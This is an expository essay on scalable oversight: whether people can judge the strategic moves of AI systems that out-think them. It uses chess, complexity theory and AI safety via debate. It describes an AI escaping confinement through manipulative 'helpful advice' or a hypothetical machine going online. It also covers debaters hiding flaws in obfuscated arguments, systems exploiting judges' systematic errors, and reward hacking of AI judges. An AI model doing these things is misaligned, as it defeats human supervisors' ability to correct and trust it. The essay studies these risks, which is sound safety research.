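# Can people judge the strategic moves of AI systems that out-think them?

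## The claim and what it means to judge a move

Supervising an AI system means judging what it does in order to approve, correct, reward or stop it. This is easiest when the supervisor is better at the task than the system. AI safety researchers worry about the reverse case, which they call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), following a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Some writers on AI risk hold that people will be bad at this because human brains are slow, human reasoning is biased, and people's understanding of the world is often wrong. They usually use chess as an example.

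*The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species*, a LessWrong post by Hart, illustrates the worry with a thought experiment. A chess player may ask an AI for the best move once per game. In a very hard position with few pieces left, he thinks he sees a way to win but uses his one request anyway. The AI names a move and claims complete certainty. The move makes no sense to him. He plays it, can't work out how to play the position that follows, and loses.

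Hart calls this a paradox, but it is resolved by defining "best". Chess players usually mean the move that leads to the best result if both sides play perfectly afterwards, but this player's result depends on how he himself plays. In an invented example, the AI's move always wins with perfect follow-up, but with his it wins only one time in ten and otherwise loses, while a quieter move leads to a draw that he can always hold. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the AI's move is worth 1 with perfect play but only 0.1 with his, and the quieter move is worth 0.5 either way. The AI could recommend the quieter move instead, but Hart points out that in some positions no move the player can understand will win. The AI could also choose every later move, but then the player would win without deciding anything further. Hart expects doctors and military commanders to face the same choice.

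The story assumes that the AI wants the player to win. One reader objected to this assumption, asking whether anyone would accept the rule of a monstrous alien because it made better decisions and claimed to share human goals. Hart agreed that nobody should hand over control so easily. A judge can therefore fail either by rejecting a good move that looks senseless or by accepting a bad one that looks good.

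### Where the argument comes from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave an early version of the claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results in safety. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly than he does, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for his masters. Over some years of his own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge called such a fast mind weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would require more than speed, and he doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would arrive at any human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

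The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise him, a superintelligence could take three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that they can split up and do in parallel.
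- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

The form of superintelligence affects how well a person can judge its work. If a system is merely fast, a reviewer can catch up when it waits. With a collective, a reviewer may be able to judge any one piece of work but not keep up with the volume. With a quality superintelligence, extra time may not help. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction for present-day software agents, stating that human supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work, and also when it works outside the reviewer's expertise.

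Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) states the claim most bluntly. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay on artificial general intelligence last updated in May 2025, he argues that people cannot check all the possibilities a smarter system considers, or tell from its output whether the consequences will be good. Less pessimistic researchers share the worry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, assumes that supervision becomes harder as the gap between AI and human capabilities widens, especially at machine scale and speed.

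### The argument in premises

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Brains are slow. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a calculation in an online supplement to their book, If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They add that this is no estimate of what simulating a neuron would take.
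2. Brains evolved for a narrow set of tasks. People have dedicated machinery for vision, as Bostrom notes, and must use slow general reasoning in many other domains, where a machine could have dedicated machinery too.
3. Human reasoning is biased and human world models are often wrong. A world model is an internal picture of how things work, which its owner uses to predict what follows from an action. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the correct design and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics that nobody then knew.
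4. Machines already outplay the best people at games of strategy.
5. So people will misjudge the moves of systems that out-think them.
6. So people will supervise such systems badly.

The argument's weak points are steps 5 and 6. Step 5 follows from the first four premises only if judging a move draws on the same abilities as finding it, which is plainly false of some problems. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Yudkowsky replies that real plans differ from sudoku because their effects depend on a world that nobody fully knows. He argues that a system whose plans people could check completely would have to be weaker than people in that domain, except in very simple settings such as tic-tac-toe. Much of the dispute is about how many important decisions resemble the sudoku and how many resemble the air conditioner.

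The step from 5 to 6 assumes that people judge without help. Shah and colleagues accept that unaided supervision will fail for sufficiently powerful systems, so they plan to use AI to help supervise them. One can therefore accept 5 without accepting 6.

### Superior systems and strategic moves

Here, a superior system is one that reliably gets better results than the best people in a stated domain. The domain has to be stated because the system may not be superior outside it. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. He cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but he knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

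The definition is deliberately based on results, not on opinions of the play. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) offers a formal alternative with three conditions. The system must outperform a representative rational player in at least one game, never do worse than that player in any game, and use strategies that human experts do not judge to be below average. The last condition may suit the paper's purpose, but using it here would assume that experts can judge such strategies, which is the point in question. A superior system need not be perfect, and a person may be right against it in a particular position. In the discussion under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post about the leading chess program, one participant describes composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep that people can solve, because every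 move is forced, while programs get lost among the possible lines of play.

A strategic move is a choice whose value depends on what follows it, including how others respond. For example, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, the former world chess champion says he sometimes looked for moves that were not the best from a purely chess point of view but suited his particular opponent.

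### How an engine chooses

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go. A traditional chess engine searches through possible continuations, starting with its own moves, then the replies to them, then the answers to those replies. One move by one player is called a ply. The continuations multiply too fast to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and evaluates the positions it has reached, giving each a number for how good it looks without playing it out. The engine then works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself, and plays the move that guarantees it the best number.

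People also search and evaluate, but in different proportions. One commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another LessWrong post, described engines as combining a deep search with a naive evaluation, and people as combining a short search with a much better evaluation. A later comment adds that the top engines now use neural networks for evaluation. Kasparov, whom Plumer (2010) quotes on his blog, thought that evaluating a handful of moves correctly mattered far more in human chess than searching ever deeper. A person judging a move can therefore go wrong by not looking far enough ahead, or by seeing the right position and misjudging it. The slowness of human brains explains the first error better than the second.

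### Five ways of judging a move

"Judging a move" covers at least five tasks, and someone can be bad at one and good at another.

**Predicting** a move means naming it before the engine plays it. A correct guess counts for much less when the move clearly stands out than when it is one of many nearly equal options. Kenneth Regan, who models players' choices statistically, makes this his main principle in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*. A judge who fails to predict the engine's moves can still be confident about who will win, a state that Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* calls Vingean uncertainty.

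**Rating.** To rate a move, such as an engine's knight sacrifice, the judge has to say who stands better after it and by how much. Chess is one of the few domains where researchers can score a person's rating against a stronger one, because, as Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, they can use engines to estimate the quality of every move.

**Comparing** two moves requires the judge to decide only which is better, such as whether Black should exchange queens or keep them on. Someone who overrates both moves by the same amount still picks the right one, so a person who rates moves poorly can still compare them reasonably well.

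**Checking a stated reason.** If a chess engine gives up a rook and the stated reason is that checkmate follows in three moves, a club player can check this by setting up the board and trying every defence. There is no such procedure for a reason like "long-term pressure on the dark squares". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of calling a machine's move comprehensible. It can mean that an expert can say why the machine preferred move A to move B, or only that an expert can list pros and cons that make A a leading candidate. The paper claims only the second for most moves of the chess program AlphaZero, and listing pros and cons falls well short of checking the reason for a move.

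**Noticing a trap.** An adviser recommends taking an undefended pawn with the queen, but four moves later the queen has no way out. Unlike in the other tasks, the adviser here deliberately looks for places where the judge makes mistakes.

Each premise affects some of these tasks more than others. Slowness most harms prediction and rating under time pressure, and matters little when someone checks a three-move mate without a time limit. Because human brains evolved for a narrow range of tasks, people should have trouble rating and comparing unfamiliar positions, where trained intuition doesn't help. Bias matters most for traps. MIRI stresses that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and a system can learn to exploit such errors. Bias can also make a judge more likely to approve a move when there is no trap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that evaluators who believe a system knows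 more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

Chess, the favourite illustration of the argument, largely leaves out one of its more worrying premises, that people may have a wrong model of the world. In chess, both sides know every rule, and no move depends on undiscovered physics. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* reserves the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for domains where people do not know all the rules and might not recognise a solution even if someone told them in advance.

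A weaker player must do worse than a stronger one, in at least some positions, at naming the stronger player's move, rating the position and comparing two moves. If he could name every move the stronger player would make, he could play those moves and be as strong. If he could rate every position as well as the stronger player, or pick the better of any two moves as reliably, he could go through the legal moves and play the best one. How often he falls short, and how badly, is an empirical question. So is how well he can check a stated reason, when the stronger player has already found the move and the idea behind it.

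### Measuring the gap

For chess the size of the capability gap has a standard measure, the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that players gain or lose with their results. If player *a* has rating Ra and player *b* has rating Rb, the expected score of *a* per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5. For a player 760 points weaker than the opponent, the exponent is 760/400 = 1.9, ten to that power is about 79.4, and E = 1/80.4, or about 0.012. That is one point in some eighty games, which could be a single win or two draws.

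In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal calls the formula's estimates somewhat crude for very large differences between players. The formula gives him a 1 in 24,000 chance against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, but he thinks the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

Rating gaps are even less reliable when the opponent is an engine. titotal puts Stockfish 14 at an estimated 3549 and Carlsen at 2853, but human ratings come mainly from games between people, and engine ratings from games between engines. The rating formula uses only differences, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change the results it predicts for games between engines. Only games between people and engines can tie the two scales together, and strong players now seldom meet engines on level terms. A gap of several hundred points between a champion and an engine is therefore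 best read as simply "very large". It also measures strength at playing whole games, and does not show how often the weaker side would make mistakes when rating, comparing or checking moves.

### What would count as evidence

Laboratory timings of thought and measurements of how far ahead players look bear on the slowness premise. The premise would be much weaker if judges with ample time did nearly as well as the system they were judging. It would be stronger if extra hours made little difference, though that result would point more to the quality of human thought than to its speed. The premise of evolved narrowness is best tested on skills that had no counterpart in our ancestors' lives, such as chess. If practice makes people reliable judges in these areas, what brains evolved to do limits them less than the premise suggests.

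Studies of reasoning errors support the bias premise to the extent that the errors persist among experts who work in their own field and get feedback. Errors that students make on unfamiliar puzzles are weaker evidence. Support for the claim about world models must come instead from records of forecasts and long-held beliefs that turned out false.

Match results show whether machines outplay people, and games in which the engine starts with pieces missing help show by how much. Neither can show whether people misjudge the machines' moves. To test that, experts have to record their judgment of a move before they learn how it turned out, and researchers have to count both the good moves the experts rejected and the bad ones they accepted. Collections of famous surprising moves are weak evidence of misjudgment because they leave out the moves that experts judged correctly.

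Testing the conclusion about supervision requires experiments that vary the capability gap and the help the judge receives, as well as records of what human reviewers catch and miss in deployed AI systems. Evidence that modest help lets weak judges reach sound verdicts on much stronger systems would weaken the conclusion. It would be stronger if verdicts got worse as the gap grew, whatever help the judges had. Most of the cleanest measurements come from board games, so their relevance depends on whether judgement in a closed game with known rules resembles judgement in other settings.

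## What theory says a weaker judge can know

### Predicting a stronger player's moves

Theory sets a clear limit on predicting a move, one of the five ways of judging it. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play those moves and be just as strong. So, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, a weaker player must fail to predict its move in some positions.

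The argument works, but it does not show how often he will fail. Suppose he predicts each move correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. Over a game of 40 moves, his chance of getting them all right is 0.95^40, or about 13%. He could predict this well and still lose nearly every game to Deep Blue, since one bad move can be enough to lose.

Arbital limits the claim to prediction without machine aid. One reader objected that a patient person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but admitted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The objection has some merit, because a person could understand each step, and the sheer amount of calculation makes Deep Blue's moves unpredictable.

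Under Vingean uncertainty, someone who cannot predict an agent's moves still knows its goal and the likely result. Deep Blue's programmers did not know where it would move, but they knew that it would try to win. As they became more confident of its strength, they could be more confident of the result but less confident of its next move.

Arbital illustrates this state with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a weaker player writes down a probability for every legal move. Even if he has no idea what Deep Blue will do, he can avoid overconfidence by giving each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to his probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

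How he should react to a surprising move also depends on his opponent. If RandomBlue plays a move he thought was poor, it probably is poor, and he can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, he has probably underrated the move and should expect to do worse than he thought.

A weaker player can often rate a surprising move correctly without understanding it, by relying on the record of whoever played it. But this is not an independent check, because he would rate one of Deep Blue's rare blunders just as highly, and a supervisor who always reasoned this way would approve everything. The inference also depends on knowing the system's goal. If an adviser is secretly working for the other side, its surprising moves are probably good for that side.

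A weaker player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still judge some of them on their merits. To play as well as Deep Blue, he would have to choose well in every position, but to supervise it he may only need to rate the one move in front of him. If that move is checkmate, he can see that, even if he would never have found it himself.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the prediction argument as a formal impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is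 by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof establishes that no person can predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions, but not that people will fail to predict most of them, or any particular one. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between the predictor's beliefs before and after seeing the action. As a simple heuristic, he takes surprise to be proportional to the difference in intelligence. The proof does not support that heuristic. If there is only one sensible way to recapture a queen, a far stronger engine will choose it just as a club player would, while a beginner may make an unexpected move.

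It is also doubtful that making the same decisions as a system makes someone as smart as the system. A person who reads the moves off a second copy of the program matches its decisions without being any smarter. The inference holds only if the person predicts the moves by their own thinking and in a comparable time. "Smarter" must also mean better at the decisions in question. If a system is smarter than people overall but no better at tic-tac-toe, a person can predict its tic-tac-toe moves without contradiction.

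Yampolskiy concludes from this result that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, although he thinks people can still make AI safer. His conclusion also assumes that nobody can be sure a system is safe without predicting each of its actions. That assumption is often false. For example, a chess program that can only output legal moves has 20 possible first moves. People can be sure that none of them will hurt anyone without knowing which one the program will choose, because they know the limits of what it can do.

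### Rich domains

Whether a judge can set such limits depends on the domain. A domain is rich if it is too large for the judge to list or bound all the useful options. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because players can fill its nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and a few simple rules are enough to draw against any opponent. No system can therefore be superior at tic-tac-toe to a person who knows those rules.

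Arbital calls a system cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Chess is much too large for people to think of them all. An uncontainable system need not be smarter than people. It may search a part of a rich domain that people find difficult and find strategies that surprise them, while still getting worse results than they do. According to Arbital, this describes most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things, so such anecdotes are poor evidence that the programs are superior.

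A simple game is a closed domain only if the system cannot act outside it. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe machine that switches its transistors so that they work as a radio, escapes onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Knowing perfect play would not help the opponent against this attack.

How much people know about a domain matters as well as its size. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. One is that chemistry is understood well enough that nobody should expect even an arbitrarily smart agent to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Another is that human psychology is complicated and people have often been surprised by the ways others found to exploit it, so new ways of manipulating someone are much harder to rule out. A more general argument is that people of the tenth century could not have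 anticipated what people of the twentieth could do, although both were human, and that we are unlikely to be the first to know all the true laws. This is a reason for caution, but the twentieth century had a thousand more years of accumulated discoveries, so the comparison does not show how far a single mind could get ahead of its judges by thinking alone.

### When checking is easier than finding

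A judge who could not have thought of a move may still be able to check it. Suppose he has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If he tries the prime numbers in turn, he will fail 22 times before he reaches 83. If someone tells him the answer is 83 × 97, he can check it with one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can be hopeless, but checking them is still easy.

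Computer scientists put problems of this kind in the class NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has supporting evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

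A claimed forced win in chess is different. Suppose White announces a forced mate in four, meaning that White can checkmate by the fourth move whatever Black does. If Black has 30 legal replies on each of his three turns before the mate, there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines to check, and White must have a good answer in every one. A single line that ends in mate proves little, because Black may have defended badly.

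Many forced mates are easier to verify than this because White keeps giving check, which leaves Black few legal replies. If Black has three replies at each of three turns, there are only 27 lines. But the number grows quickly with depth. A mate in eight with 30 replies at each of seven turns would have almost 22 billion lines.

Another way to test White's claim is to have two strong players play it out. The judge follows one line, four moves by White and three by Black, and checks whether the final position is checkmate. If White has a forced mate, perfect play by White will produce checkmate; otherwise, perfect play by Black will prevent it. The judge needs to know the rules, but he doesn't have to evaluate any moves or check the other 26,999 lines, because he relies on Black's skill to find a defense if there is one.

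### The debate procedure

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this idea to supervise AI systems. Two equally able systems receive a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears every consideration about Alaska and Bali, just as the judge of a forced mate never sees every line. The hope is that each debater will attack the other's weakest point, so that the one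 line of argument the judge hears is the decisive one.

This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They do have a mathematical result for an idealised version, in which a polynomial-time rule H replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The range of questions that such a debate can settle depends on the number of statements:

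| Statements | What perfect debaters can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is H(q) true? | P |
| One | Is there an x that makes H(q, x) true? | NP |
| Two | Is there an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y? | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | The same, with "there is" and "for every" alternating throughout | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof uses the standard result that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form shown in the last row of the table. Alice chooses the value for each "there is" and Bob chooses the value for each "for every", so Alice can force a win exactly when the statement is true.

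Irving and colleagues give counting prime numbers as an example. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to about a trillion. Checking every number would take far too long. Bob thinks she is lying, so Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and test whether that one number is prime.

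The judge may not need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits. With logarithms to base 2, that is fewer than 23 bits for a million gates. They also prove that the questions a judge can decide by inspecting a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class that debate can decide efficiently. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows at least as fast as log n.

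This is good news about the judge's workload but less informative about his competence, because the count does not measure how hard the material is for a person to understand.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem lets one choose the judge to suit the problem, but it does not show that a human is a suitable judge for the questions people care about. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an oracle that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. This model fits poorly when a tired person answers the same question differently in the morning and the afternoon.

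Irving and colleagues consider how much a human judge would have to understand by imagining a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they have narrowed their disagreement to one small inference, which the judge may be able to check even if he doesn't know what the words in it mean. Alice cannot keep moving her objection because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking logical statements that contain words they don't understand.

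Much ordinary reasoning is harder to reduce to one small inference. A doctor may believe a diagnosis because of ten weak signs, none of them decisive. In a debate, one debater can sum up the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly if the considerations are simply added together, but they are not sure it works in general.

Another assumption is that the debaters are real opponents of about equal strength. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that if the rewards are not zero-sum, the debaters have a reason to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. If one debater is much stronger, it may win while arguing for the wrong answer. A chess grandmaster, for example, can falsely claim to have a forced mate and still checkmate a beginner. Using two copies of the same system solves the problem of unequal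 strength.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters with unlimited computing power would find the flaw in any false argument, but real ones may not. In the simplest kind of recursive debate, debater A splits a question into smaller subproblems and states an answer to each. B picks an answer he thinks is wrong, and the debate moves on to that subproblem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how A can abuse this by choosing subproblems so that only one answer is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which. Faced with such an "obfuscated argument", B may know that the conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument fails. Making the debaters equally able doesn't help, because A doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

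The judge can't solve the problem by believing B's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct. If the judge accepts such claims, correct arguments will lose whenever they are long enough, but if the judge rejects them, obfuscated arguments will win.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, a more realistic version in which the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a contest in which two polynomial-time debaters try to convince a more efficient verifier. The honest debater can still lose if the opponent presents subproblems that the honest debater can't solve in the time available.

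The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 addresses this by changing B's task. B, the estimator, gives a probability that each of A's answers is right, instead of having to find the wrong one. A, the prover, has to show that one of these probabilities is inaccurate.

Suppose A presents 100 answers, one of them wrong, and neither debater can tell which. B says that each answer is 99% likely to be right. These estimates correctly imply one expected mistake, and they give the judge no reason to accept A's conclusion. To beat B, A has to point to an answer for which 99% is clearly the wrong estimate. A can't do that without knowing which answer is wrong, so A's ignorance now helps B.

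A can try again by hiding the flaw one level further down. For this simple kind of obfuscation, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras find that B's probability will then be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of subproblems, or one in ten thousand if there are 100. The general protocol gives rewards in every round. It also assumes stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the answer to the main question. So it reduces the problem of obfuscation, but it doesn't make every question in PSPACE safe to debate with realistic systems.

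### Judges who make regular mistakes

The protocols described so far help a judge who is slow or ignorant, as long as he answers the final small question correctly. If he answers it wrongly, it may not matter how well the honest debater argued. As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) puts it, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

Average accuracy can be very misleading here. Suppose a judge of forced mates is right about 99% of final positions but always misses a certain kind of escape. An attacker who knows this will try to steer the game towards a position of that kind. If the attacker succeeds, the judge will accept a mate that isn't there, however accurate it is on other positions. Carro and colleagues call this failure judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the same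 failure in AI judges, where the systems being trained learn to fool the judge into giving high rewards. They report that adding a debate opponent reduces it.

An experiment in the 2018 debate paper shows on a small scale how debate can help a weak judge. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had two programs, one honest and one lying, each commit to a digit and take turns revealing pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit.

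With random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were fairly scattered. The debaters' successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

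An obvious remedy is to use several human judges. If three people each make a mistake 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, however many judges there are.

According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that juries may reduce the danger if the jurors are diverse, and that the crucial test is how well judges do on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, also calls systematic human error a weak point of debate, and notes that Anthropic's research agenda does too. The post looks for changes to the procedure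 that would partly reduce the problem.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists four bottlenecks in human supervision besides bias: contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning and limited expertise. The results on debate query complexity are most relevant to limited attention, and breaking arguments into small steps may partly compensate for limited expertise. Theorems of this kind cannot determine what a judge should do when people disagree about which outcomes are good.

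### Is checking easier in practice?

Researchers disagree about how far judges can rely on a solution being easier to check than to find. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper, thinks checking is usually easier in practice. The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth are more doubtful.

The debate paper starts from cases that favour Christiano's view. People who could not program a robot to do a backflip can see whether it has done one. When people cannot judge an answer directly, a second system may be able to point out a flaw in it. If they cannot judge that criticism either, it may have a flaw of its own that can be pointed out. Each step gives them something easier to judge than the original question.

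If important plans depend on a world that nobody fully knows, as Yudkowsky holds, there may be no final step at which people can check for themselves. Checking an answer can also be harder than finding one, even when every rule is known. It is easy to write a computer program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, extends this to any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

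The optimists reply that a supervisor can insist on programs that come with a proof that he or a trusted checker can follow. AI systems can already write formal proofs of some mathematical results. The supervisor would have to reject good work that lacks such a proof, though. He would lose little if most valuable work can include one, but he would give up much of what made the system worth using if the most valuable plans are like an air conditioner design shown to someone from the Middle Ages.

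A second disagreement concerns what happens when a system searches for something the judge will approve. Suppose there are a million possible plans, of which ten are good and the rest are bad. The judge recognises all the good ones and rejects 99.9% of the bad ones, so about 1,000 bad plans still pass. If the system picks at random among the plans the judge would approve, the chance that it picks a bad one is about 99%. These numbers are invented, and an opponent who exposed most of the thousand bad plans would improve the odds a lot, but they show that a judge can be very good at checking individual plans and still be a poor guide for a system that searches through enough of them.

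Whether a judge can check a plan depends on the kind of plan, how far the system is ahead of him, and the help he gets. A proof that checking is easier than finding would therefore not settle the matter. Even if checking a plan takes a hundredth of the ability needed to find it, a judge may fall short when the system is far enough ahead. He may also be able to check a particular plan well enough even if checking is generally harder than finding.

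What a weaker judge can know also depends on whether the argument ends in a result he can see. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go, but may not be able to tell which moves were mistakes, even when he knows the whole game. Two systems debating a military plan or an economic policy usually can't carry it out and show the judge the result. They can only tell him what they expect to happen, and he has to decide which to believe.

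## How fast people think and how far they look ahead

### Slow neurons

Arguments that brains are slow usually start with the speed of the brain's parts. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, compare the fastest neurons with transistors, which switch billions of times a second. A typical neuron in the cortex is slower than the fastest ones and fires only a few times a second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of how fast people take in information and act on it. Signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second along the body's fastest nerve fibres, compared with a large fraction of the speed of light along a wire.

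These figures are a poor guide to how long a brain takes to do a task, because billions of neurons work at the same time. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each, and each module analyses its own small patch of the scene. When people pick out pictures of animals, their eyes start moving in response after about 120 milliseconds. *A high-capacity model for one shot association learning in the brain* points out that this leaves each region of the brain only 10 to 20 milliseconds, enough for one or very few spikes per neuron. Computers could not match people at this kind of task until the 2010s, although their clocks had long been millions of times faster.

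Working in parallel helps most when a task splits into independent pieces, as recognizing a picture does. It helps much less when each step depends on the one before, as when a chess player works out a reply to a reply. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person therefore applies better to step-by-step reasoning than to recognition.

### Ten bits a second

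Zheng and Meister, biologists at Caltech, estimate the speed of thought from people's behavior rather than from their neurons. They measure it in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. They ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

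An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, rather than the five or six it would carry if all the keys were equally likely. The typist therefore works at about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability.

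Slow fingers might explain the low figure, so Zheng and Meister also look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. These people study the cube first and only then start turning it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so it takes 65 bits to know which one it is in. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits a second for looking alone. Other activities in the survey give these rates:

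| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several signals in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The range is wide, so 10 bits a second is best treated as an order of magnitude. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a lower rate, 3 to 4 bits a second, for cognitive control, the processes that select what reaches the conscious mind (*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*). The cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained why people take in something like 100 million times more information than they use in their behaviour.

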